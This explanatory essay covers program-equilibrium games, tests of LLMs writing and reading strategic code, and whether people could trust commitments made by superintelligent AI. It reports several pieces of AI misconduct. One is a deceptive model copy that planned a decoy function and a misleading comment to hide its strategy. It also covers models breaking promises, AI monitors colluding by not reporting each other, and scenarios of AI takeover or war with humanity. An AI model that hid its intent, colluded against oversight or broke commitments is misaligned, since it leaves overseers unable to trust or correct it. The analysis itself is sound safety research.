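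Under full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. Both players cooperate every time in one group, 61% of the time in another, and never in the last. In simulated evolution, where programs with above-average payoffs became more common, all 1,000 random starting mixtures of the programs ended in full cooperation.

FairBot survived in all 1,000 runs, and CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived alongside it in 955. CooperateBot can survive because FairBot defects against DefectBot, which lowers DefectBot's average payoff. If a fraction *f* of the population is FairBot and the rest is CooperateBot, DefectBot averages 4(1 − *f*) + *f* = 4 − 3*f*. This is no more than the 3 that FairBot and CooperateBot each average, as long as *f* is at least a third.

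To study partial transparency, the team gave each program a belief about which opponent it faces. The program works out what it would do against each possible opponent, and cooperates if the total probability of those it would cooperate with reaches a threshold, which the team calls its caution. A program with 80% caution, for example, cooperates if it is at least 80% sure that it faces one of those opponents. FairBot is exploitable under this rule, because its belief may give too little probability to the defector it is actually facing.

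The beliefs gave most weight to the real opponent and less to programs that were less like it. Similarity was measured in one version by how programs acted against the eight opponents, and in the other by how many edits it took to turn one program's code into the other's. Transparency, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a belief removes. Narrowing eight equally likely programs down to four counts as 0.33, and down to two as 0.67. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

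| Caution | Beliefs based on behaviour | Beliefs based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With 80% caution and beliefs based on behaviour, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation was also an equilibrium outcome, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection except in a few narrow ranges, where they cycled without settling and both players cooperated only about a fifth of the time.

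These thresholds depend heavily on the programs. Each belief assigns the highest probability to the real opponent, so a program that picked the most likely candidate could identify its opponent at any transparency above 0. The eight programs don't do this, and others might have cooperated with much less information. The results also assume that FairBot can't find certain proofs that another program's search has failed, which is the open question that also affects PrudentBot. If it can find them, full cooperation still emerges at high transparency but also appears in isolated lower ranges, so there is no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always makes more outcomes possible.

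### Cooperating with whatever is similar

Agents may be able to cooperate with even less information. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld and four co-authors proposed games in which each program receives only one number, measuring how similar the two programs are, and uses it to choose an action or a probability for each action.

Suppose Ann and Bob both submit the rule "cooperate if we are similar enough, and otherwise defect", and each program receives a number measuring how similar the two are. Ann's program cooperates with similar programs, so if Bob's is similar to hers, it probably does too. CliqueBot is the extreme case in which only an exact copy is similar enough. Under a less strict rule, the programs can still cooperate if Bob's code has an extra space.

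The measure doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose both programs see the same reading, which is "similar" with probability *s* when both players submit this rule, and with probability *f* when one of them submits a program that always defects. Two players who follow the rule average 3*s* + (1 − *s*) = 1 + 2*s*. A player who switches to always defecting averages 4*f* + (1 − *f*) = 1 + 3*f*. Switching therefore brings no gain if *f* is at most two-thirds of *s*. For example, if the reading is "similar" 90% of the time for two players who follow the rule, it can also be "similar" up to 60% of the time when one player always defects, and switching still brings no gain.

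The measure must also pick up smaller changes. If Bob's program defected in one game out of a hundred and the measured similarity stayed the same, he would average 3.01 instead of 3, and he would then have the same reason to defect a little more. Measuring similarity by the text of the code is risky because changing one word from "cooperate" to "defect" barely alters the text but reverses what the program does.

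Oesterheld says in Filan's interview that it is hard to tell how similar two human players are, even if they are brothers, but that it is common for software to have several copies of the same program. Two copies of one language model might therefore have good reason to think they will act alike, even without reading each other's weights.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar ones. It wrote ten pairs of programs, writing each program independently of its partner, and each pair played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. Once both had cooperated in a round, both cooperated again in the next in 305 of 306 cases. But the instructions also included a suggestion to cooperate at first and fall back on tit for tat, which would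 produce much the same pattern. A one-round game would have better tested whether the programs recognised each other as similar.

### Tournaments of programs that read each other

People have also written programs for public tournaments in which each entry receives its opponent's source code. Some took place on Manifold, a website where users bet on future events. The rules of *which 240 character program wins* disqualified any program that took more than a second to answer, and *Who will win the second installment of the Manifold iterated prisoner's dilemma* limited code to 300 characters. These limits leave little room for proofs or long simulations.

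This is why Filan thinks that many entrants in his tournament did better than nothing by checking the opponent's code for a phrase that promises cooperation. But including the phrase and defecting anyway is clearly an undetectable deviation. Against opponents that check only for the phrase, a program that does this scores exactly 1 more per game than one that contains the phrase and cooperates. The theorem implies that if everyone relied on the phrase, cooperation could not be an equilibrium. It could still succeed in a single tournament, because entrants chose their programs before seeing who was cheating.

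Filan realised afterwards that he could have used recognition differently. Each person could enter three programs and bet on the winner. He thinks the best plan was to enter one favourite and two helpers that cooperated with it and defected against every other program.

In an earlier tournament, run by Alex Mennen on the forum LessWrong in 2013, reading the opponent's code didn't help much. The top three of the 21 entries ignored it and chose at random, and the winner was biased towards defecting. The three scored 39, 38 and 36 points, so luck may well have decided their order. Oesterheld's recollection of a winner that contained the right words and defected anyway doesn't fit this result, but he may have been thinking of another tournament.

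### Can language models read strategic code?

A language model can read code much more flexibly than a program that looks for a phrase. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this with 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They asked models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. They also made a version with the comments removed and the names scrambled, so that the models couldn't rely on helpful names such as "Tit for Tat". The table shows how often some of the models were right.

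| Model | Original code, immediate answer | Original code, after reasoning | Scrambled code, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 40% | 80% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 60% | 84% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 85% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| o4-mini (always reasons first) | – | 88% | 84% |

The small drop for scrambled code suggests that the better models were following the logic of the programs, not just recognising famous names. They did worse on programs that made random choices.

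An agent could use such a prediction in place of FairBot's proof, but even the best model in the table was wrong about one program in eight, even though nobody had written these programs to mislead a reader. An opponent with access to the same model could try many versions of a program until it found one that the model misjudged.

### Language models that play against each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then tested two copies of another model, Kimi-K2. In each of ten stages, both copies wrote a program, and the two programs played a game against each other. Before writing the next program, each copy saw its opponent's last program and the results so far. The programs could also read each other's current code during the game. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

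The two games were a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid that always contains one red and one blue coin. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Cooperating therefore means leaving the other player's coins alone.

Some of the copies had to maximise their score, some had to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some could mislead their opponents when it helped. All three types generally scored best against the cooperative type. The other two exploited it to some extent, but the deceptive type didn't do much better than its opponents.

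GPT-4o, another language model, classified the tactics. It classified only about 10% of the programs written after the first stage as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. The cooperative type mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program, and sometimes copied parts of it. The deceptive type tried hardest to exploit weaknesses, and was the only type that often wrote programs GPT-4o classified as meant to mislead.

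In one run of the Coin Game, a deceptive copy noticed that its opponent's last program moved predictably. It planned to predict the opponent's reply to each of its own possible moves and choose the move with the best result. It also planned to hide this behind a decoy function that would never run and a comment calling the program a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program made the predictions but contained neither the decoy nor the comment, so anyone who read the code could see what it did. GPT-4o's input included the written plans as well as the code, so its count may include some deceptions that appeared only in the plans.

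### How well did the theory do?

The results of these games fit some of the theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler from stage to stage and settled on versions of tit for tat, roughly in line with Axelrod's advice. In the Coin Game, which is harder to play well, they became more complicated until the last stage.

The theory of program equilibrium also predicts that many outcomes can be stable. In simulations of evolution based on the payoffs, a population playing the Prisoner's Dilemma could end up either all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on its starting mixture. In the Coin Game, the type that simply maximised its score always took over. But these simulations compared only three types of player, so they don't show that any particular pair of programs was in equilibrium.

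This work does not test the main prediction, that reading code makes cooperation possible in a single round. The programs read their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when they relied on how the opponent had behaved. With ten rounds and ten stages, they could learn to cooperate by rewarding and punishing each other, as players without access to code can. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier experiment in which learning agents that were transparent to each other did not learn to cooperate, so agents may not learn to reach a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists.

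Lin and colleagues instead give the language model o4-mini the opponent's program and ask it to write the best response. Their method then runs the new program and uses any error messages and the resulting score to improve the next attempt. After several attempts, the other player takes its turn to respond.

They tested the method on three games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In one, each gets 11 if both choose their first action, but each loses 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. The programs found the best outcome almost immediately in all three games. The method did less well in a game where two players must collect food together on a grid. Scores rose and fell, some programs failed to run, and the best pair appeared at the 16th step.

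Players with identical payoffs have no reason to exploit each other, so these results are weak evidence about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Also, the language model reads Bob's program while writing Ann's, but her finished program doesn't read his, so she is responding to a leader whose policy she knows. If Bob's finished program doesn't read hers either, best responses lead both to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as they would without programs.

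### Cooperation against third parties

More transparency between AI systems can also help them cooperate against someone else, as Filan's two helpers would have done against the other entrants. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with this. Some methods for keeping AI systems safe have one system check another's work and report any problems. If each system does better by reporting the other, but both prefer neither reporting to both reporting, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which people want them to defect by reporting each other.

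The experiment with eight programs then suggests limiting what the systems can learn about each other. But a modest limit might have no effect. With 80% caution and beliefs based on behaviour, full cooperation continued when transparency was reduced from 1 to 0.5, and ended only below 0.48. Hiding much from two copies of the same model may also be hard, because each already has a lot of information about the other. A limit that worked would also prevent useful cooperation, for example between two systems negotiating a deal for their owners.

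## Could people rely on the commitments of a superintelligence?

Suppose Bob is a superintelligence that promises to do something for Ann later in return for her help now. She can't read his code, as programs in a program game can read each other's, and she has to decide whether to help before he has kept his promise. To rely on it, she would need to know three things.

1. The rule Bob shows her is the rule he really follows.
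2. He will still follow it after he has learned more or rewritten himself.
3. He will still gain by keeping his word when the time comes, perhaps because he wants people to go on believing him. If not, something else must bind him.

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare such a decision to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000, so she should buy only if she is more than 80% sure that the car works. If Ann also needs to be 80% sure and her three conditions are independent, being 90% sure of each isn't enough, because the chance that all of them hold is only 73%.

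### The case against making deals

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a young AI that doesn't care about people at all but is still weak enough for people to shut down. The AI promises that if people let it grow into a superintelligence, it will spend a good part of the universe's resources on a future they would like. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people should refuse, both because of the AI's incentives and because of its values.

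The argument about incentives is that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word, while keeping it would mean giving up a lot. The AI might want to bind itself early on. For example, if a reckless developer were two months away from building a second AI that would kill everyone and destroy the first AI, the first AI would have a lot to gain from an honest deal. But even if it could bind itself, people couldn't tell a real commitment from a lie, or from a sincere mistake about what it will want later. It could offer them tools for reading its mind, but they couldn't tell whether the tools worked. An AI clever enough to design good safeguards for people could also build in a way around those safeguards.

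Two superintelligences might solve this problem by reading each other's minds, as two FairBots do. They could also build a third superintelligence that they both trust, and gradually hand power to it. People can't read minds well enough to use either method.

How well would they have to read an AI to give it a reason to bind itself? Suppose keeping the deal would cost it a share *s* of everything it could otherwise have. People release it with probability *k* if it would keep the deal, and with probability *r* if it wouldn't. It does better by binding itself if

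*k*(1 − *s*) > *r*.

If *s* is 10% and people release half of the AIs that would keep the deal, an AI does better by binding itself as long as people release fewer than 45% of the others. So even a poor test could give an AI a reason to be honest, provided it can bind its later self and can't tell in advance whether people would catch a lie. But people would need a much better test to be safe. If half of all AIs were honest and people released 50% of those and 44% of the rest, only about 53% of the released AIs would keep their word.

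### Would an AI value keeping its word?

An AI that valued promise-keeping for its own sake would keep its promises without any threat of punishment. Yudkowsky and Soares think such an AI is unlikely. They believe people have a sense of honour because the benefits of a good reputation come mostly in the distant future, and natural selection couldn't easily produce people who keep promises only when their reputation is at stake, so it produced a general dislike of cheating. They doubt that AI training would happen to find the same solution. Training an AI to keep deals might give it some related preference, but perhaps a strange one, just as selection for reproduction left people with a taste for ice cream.

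They accept that weaker AIs trained to talk like honourable people may keep their deals. But they would regard a superintelligence as a different person from the AI that made the promise, and they don't expect it to keep that promise, just as most adults don't feel bound by what they promised at the age of four.

The argument about values is less certain than the one about incentives because it relies on an analogy with evolution. Unlike evolution, developers can specifically reward an AI for keeping a promise when the AI would gain by breaking it. However, they can do this only where they can detect cheating, and a superintelligence might cheat where they can't.

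Current language models often fail to do what they say they will. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined 525 promises to send money or products that models made by email in simulated business competitions. The models kept 31.5% of the 467 promises in neutral emails and 56.9% of the 58 promises in emails that the researchers had labelled misaligned. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, kept 29% of its promises in neutral emails and 83% in misaligned ones. A model may break a promise because it forgot it, so these figures don't measure what the models value. But they are a reason not to treat what a model says it will do as a reliable forecast.

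### Trusting a design

Ann might be able to rely on Bob without reading his mind if she knows how he was built. One participant in an online discussion gave the example of AlphaZero, a chess program from which grandmasters learned new ideas. Nobody can follow its millions of weights, but its training was simple and rewarded only winning, so we can be confident that it would never take a bribe to lose, even if it understood bribes. Similarly, if people knew that a system's design made it value keeping promises, they could trust its promises without being able to predict its other actions.

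Another participant replied that nobody has yet built an agent with a robust design and known goals. AlphaZero is an easy case because it can only choose moves. A more general agent may learn a goal that its makers didn't intend, like the robot that learned to look for red squares instead of solving mazes. KataGo's training also rewarded winning, and it still lost to the ring attack. We can infer from its design that it won't lose on purpose, but it could still lose by mistake. Similarly, Bob's design might assure Ann that he won't lie, but he could still interpret an old promise differently than she does.

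This kind of trust doesn't necessarily weaken as Bob becomes more intelligent, because it doesn't depend on Ann following his reasoning. If he really values keeping promises, he has a reason to preserve that value when he rewrites himself, since a version of him without it would break more promises. But if his makers got the value slightly wrong, he has the same reason to preserve the flawed version.

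### Proving which code runs

A good design helps only if Bob is running it. Engineers already use several methods to show what a computer is running when the software is ordinary.

- **Reproducible builds.** Programmers publish source code in such a way that anyone who compiles it gets exactly the same file as the one they distribute. People can then check that the file contains nothing extra by comparing short fingerprints calculated from the two files.
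- **Attested hardware.** A chip holds a secret key that its owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Ann sends it a random number, and the chip signs that number together with a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. She checks the signature using information from the manufacturer. The random number prevents Bob from sending her an old answer.
- **Smart contracts.** Many computers run the same small program and must agree on the result, so no single owner can change it. The program can hold a deposit and pay it out under a fixed rule.

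These methods prove much less about a neural network than about a short program.

| Method | What it can show about a neural network | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | Which data and training procedure produced the weights, if someone can repeat the training exactly | How the network will behave |
| Attested hardware | Which weights a particular chip has loaded | How they will behave, and what runs on other chips |
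| Smart contract | What will happen to a deposit under the published rule | Anything the contract can't observe or control |

Repeating a large training run would be very expensive, and tiny rounding differences between computers can change the resulting weights. Attested hardware is more practical. Ann could test a copy of Bob's network, then use the hardware to confirm that the same weights are running when they make a deal. But the network might behave differently once it can tell that the test is over, and Ann could not detect this deviation. If Bob keeps notes or goes on learning, his behaviour can also change while the original weights file stays the same.

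It may be more useful to prove something about a small program that controls what the network can do. Suppose all of Bob's payments go through a program that sends at most $1,000 a day. Ann can read that program, and she can use attested hardware to check that it is running. She can then rely on that limit without knowing what Bob wants, as long as he has no other way to send money.

This helps less as the difference in power grows. Researchers have extracted secret keys from commercial chips, and a superintelligence might find flaws that nobody else has noticed. Deposits have a limit too. If Bob deposits $1 million and people would detect a breach 80% of the time, he expects to lose $800,000 by cheating. That could deter him from cheating on an ordinary sale, but not from breaking a promise by taking over the economy.

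### Would it pay to leave people something?

Even if nothing outside Bob can bind him, his own interests might restrain him. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) considers a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, and the superintelligence can buy or steal it. Thompson then makes the people's position worse step by step.

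| People's position | What restrains the superintelligence | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Fines, or limits on its electricity and computing power | Punishing theft costs people less than tolerating it |
| They can't punish theft, but can move to a rival superintelligence | It loses their future output if they leave | It is patient enough |
| They can neither punish theft nor leave | They produce less if it takes everything | It is patient enough |
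| It has only one chance to take from them | They produce only what they need unless it pays in advance | It is willing to wait for delivery |

In the second and third cases, the superintelligence can steal everything and get *S* now, but it then gets only *s* in each later year. If it takes a smaller share, it gets *T* every year. Let δ be how much it values a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now. It takes the smaller share if

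δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose a superintelligence gets 100 now and 5 every year after that if it steals everything, or 30 every year if it collects a tax. It prefers the tax if its discount factor δ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it could back itself up and wouldn't die of old age. He concludes that people face the worst outcome only if the superintelligence is impatient and they can neither punish it nor leave.

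This conclusion depends on people remaining worth taxing. If the superintelligence could run the mines with its own machines after robbing everyone, *s* might be 50 instead of 5. Not robbing people would then be worthwhile only if 50δ were at least 70, which is impossible because δ is less than 1. A patient superintelligence would have even more reason to replace people, since it would care about the higher income in later years. Thompson argues that even if the superintelligence were better at everything, people could still do simple work while it did things only it could do. But their work would also have to be worth more to it than the land and energy they use.

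Thompson discusses a self-sufficient superintelligence only briefly, and suggests that people might pay it to do them less harm. They would need something that it wanted and couldn't take. A superintelligence that showed restraint might still not treat people well, since Thompson's reasoning also applies to a slave-owner who feeds and educates people because they then produce more.

In the model, Bob does have a reason to want people to believe him. If they expect him to take half their output, they might make 60, and he would get 30. If they trust him to take only 30%, they might make 120, and he would get 36. They could judge his promises by his record, without reading his code, because he would lose future income by breaking his word. But his record is much less useful for predicting what he will do once he no longer needs their output.

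In the last case in the table, people don't have to rely on Bob's promise, because he pays before they deliver. If trading is worth 40 to him and ignoring them is worth 30, he pays in advance as long as he values the later delivery at 75% or more of what an immediate one would be worth. However, Thompson's game ends when the zinc arrives, so it leaves out the possibility that Bob then takes his payment back. People would be safer with a payment they can use up at once, such as medical treatment.

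### Many small contracts

Thompson's superintelligence deals with people because it expects to gain from future dealings with them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose using the law to give AIs this kind of incentive. They model AIs and humanity as two players who can each attack the other or leave it in peace. If both attack, each gets a payoff of 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both attack.

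A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. A legal right not to be deleted makes AIs better off only at people's expense, so AIs would expect people to repeal it. It also works only with some payoffs. AIs must get more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting, and people must keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving AIs alone. These conditions can't both be met if there is only 3,999 to share.

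Salib and Goldstein instead propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power, and a court could enforce the deal. Each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

They leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally only increase the number of trades needed. But if the discount is steep enough, no number of trades would suffice. If each trade is worth 1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 300. The series reaches 5,000 only if the discount is at most 0.06% per trade, which is plausible only if trades are very frequent.

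Trade also doesn't remove the danger that each side attacks because it expects the other to. Contracts make peace an equilibrium, but mutual attack is still one. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side in the long run. If people think the AIs will stay peaceful with probability *q*, they expect 6,000*q* from peace and 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*) from attacking. Peace is better for them only if *q* is more than half.

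Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. For instance, Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence. But neither group could easily do without the other or destroy it. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is mainly for AIs that are, within wide margins, about as powerful as humans. They acknowledge that much stronger systems might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them, though they think human work could remain valuable to AIs for longer than many expect.

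### When one side keeps getting stronger

A deal that suits an AI today may not suit it once it becomes much more powerful. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* explains how this can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid.

Suppose people and an AI share $100 a year for ten years. A war would destroy a fifth of this income, and the winner would take the rest every year. People have an 80% chance of winning now, so they expect $64 a year from fighting, and the AI expects $16. Both would do better under an agreement that gives people $70 a year and the AI $30.

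But suppose the AI will be much stronger after the first year, and people's chance of winning will fall to 5%. The AI could then expect $76 a year from fighting, so it would leave people at most $24 a year. Even if it gave them all $100 in the first year, they would get no more than $316 over the ten years, compared with $640 on average from fighting now. They therefore have a reason to attack at once, and the AI has a reason to attack before they do. The AI gains from being believed only while it is still too weak to break its promise. If it could convince people then that it would keep to the original agreement, it would get $300 instead of the $160 it expects from an immediate war.

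Goldstein suggests limiting increases in AI capabilities to make such promises easier to keep. He also thinks these models don't apply to systems far stronger than people. Someone who steps on an anthill doesn't bargain with the ants, because fighting them takes almost no effort.

The same problem can end a long series of trades. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that European powers broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist. The Europeans were in effect playing the last round of a repeated game. By the time people notice that a superintelligence has reached its last round, it may be too late to stop trading with it.

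### Deals without contact

Some decision theorists think agents could make deals, called acausal trades, without ever communicating. Each agent predicts what the other would do in return for its help, and acts on that prediction. For example, Ann might do something a distant superintelligence wants because she expects it to do something for her in return.

Ann would have to predict that the superintelligence exists, what it wants, and that it will repay her only if she helps. The last prediction is especially hard. In the earlier condition, *k* is now the chance that Ann helps if the superintelligence would repay her, and *r* is the chance that she helps if it wouldn't. If she is only guessing, *k* and *r* are equal, and the superintelligence gains nothing by repaying her. Sceptics conclude that people can't take part in such deals. One adds that if only the superintelligence can predict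 the other side, the result is closer to manipulation than to trade.

Defenders reply that a superintelligence could make its conduct easy to predict by adopting a simple policy, such as repaying everyone who helps. But the argument for simple policies depends on Ann being able to read the policy before choosing. Without contact, she would have to work out from general principles which policy a superintelligence would adopt. It might equally repay only those who wouldn't have helped without expecting repayment.

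Another proposal requires people to predict much less. People would promise that if their descendants ever control a friendly superintelligence, it will simulate worlds in which an unfriendly AI has taken over, and give real planets to the simulated AIs that spare people. An unfriendly AI in the real world might spare people too, because it couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation. If sparing them means giving up one planet if it is in the real world but gaining ten if it is in a simulation, it should spare them if it thinks the chance of being in a simulation is more than 1 in 11.

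Critics object that there are far too many possible AIs for anyone to simulate more than a tiny fraction, so any particular AI should be almost certain that it is real. Supporters answer that a young AI wouldn't know which histories are likely in the real world, so the details of its own history wouldn't help it decide whether it is real. If half of all civilisations kept control of their AIs, and each of those civilisations ran two simulations, two-thirds of the AIs that seemed to have taken over would be simulated. The dispute remains unsettled. The proposal also requires the AI to trust people's descendants to reward it, and people today have no sure way to make them do so.
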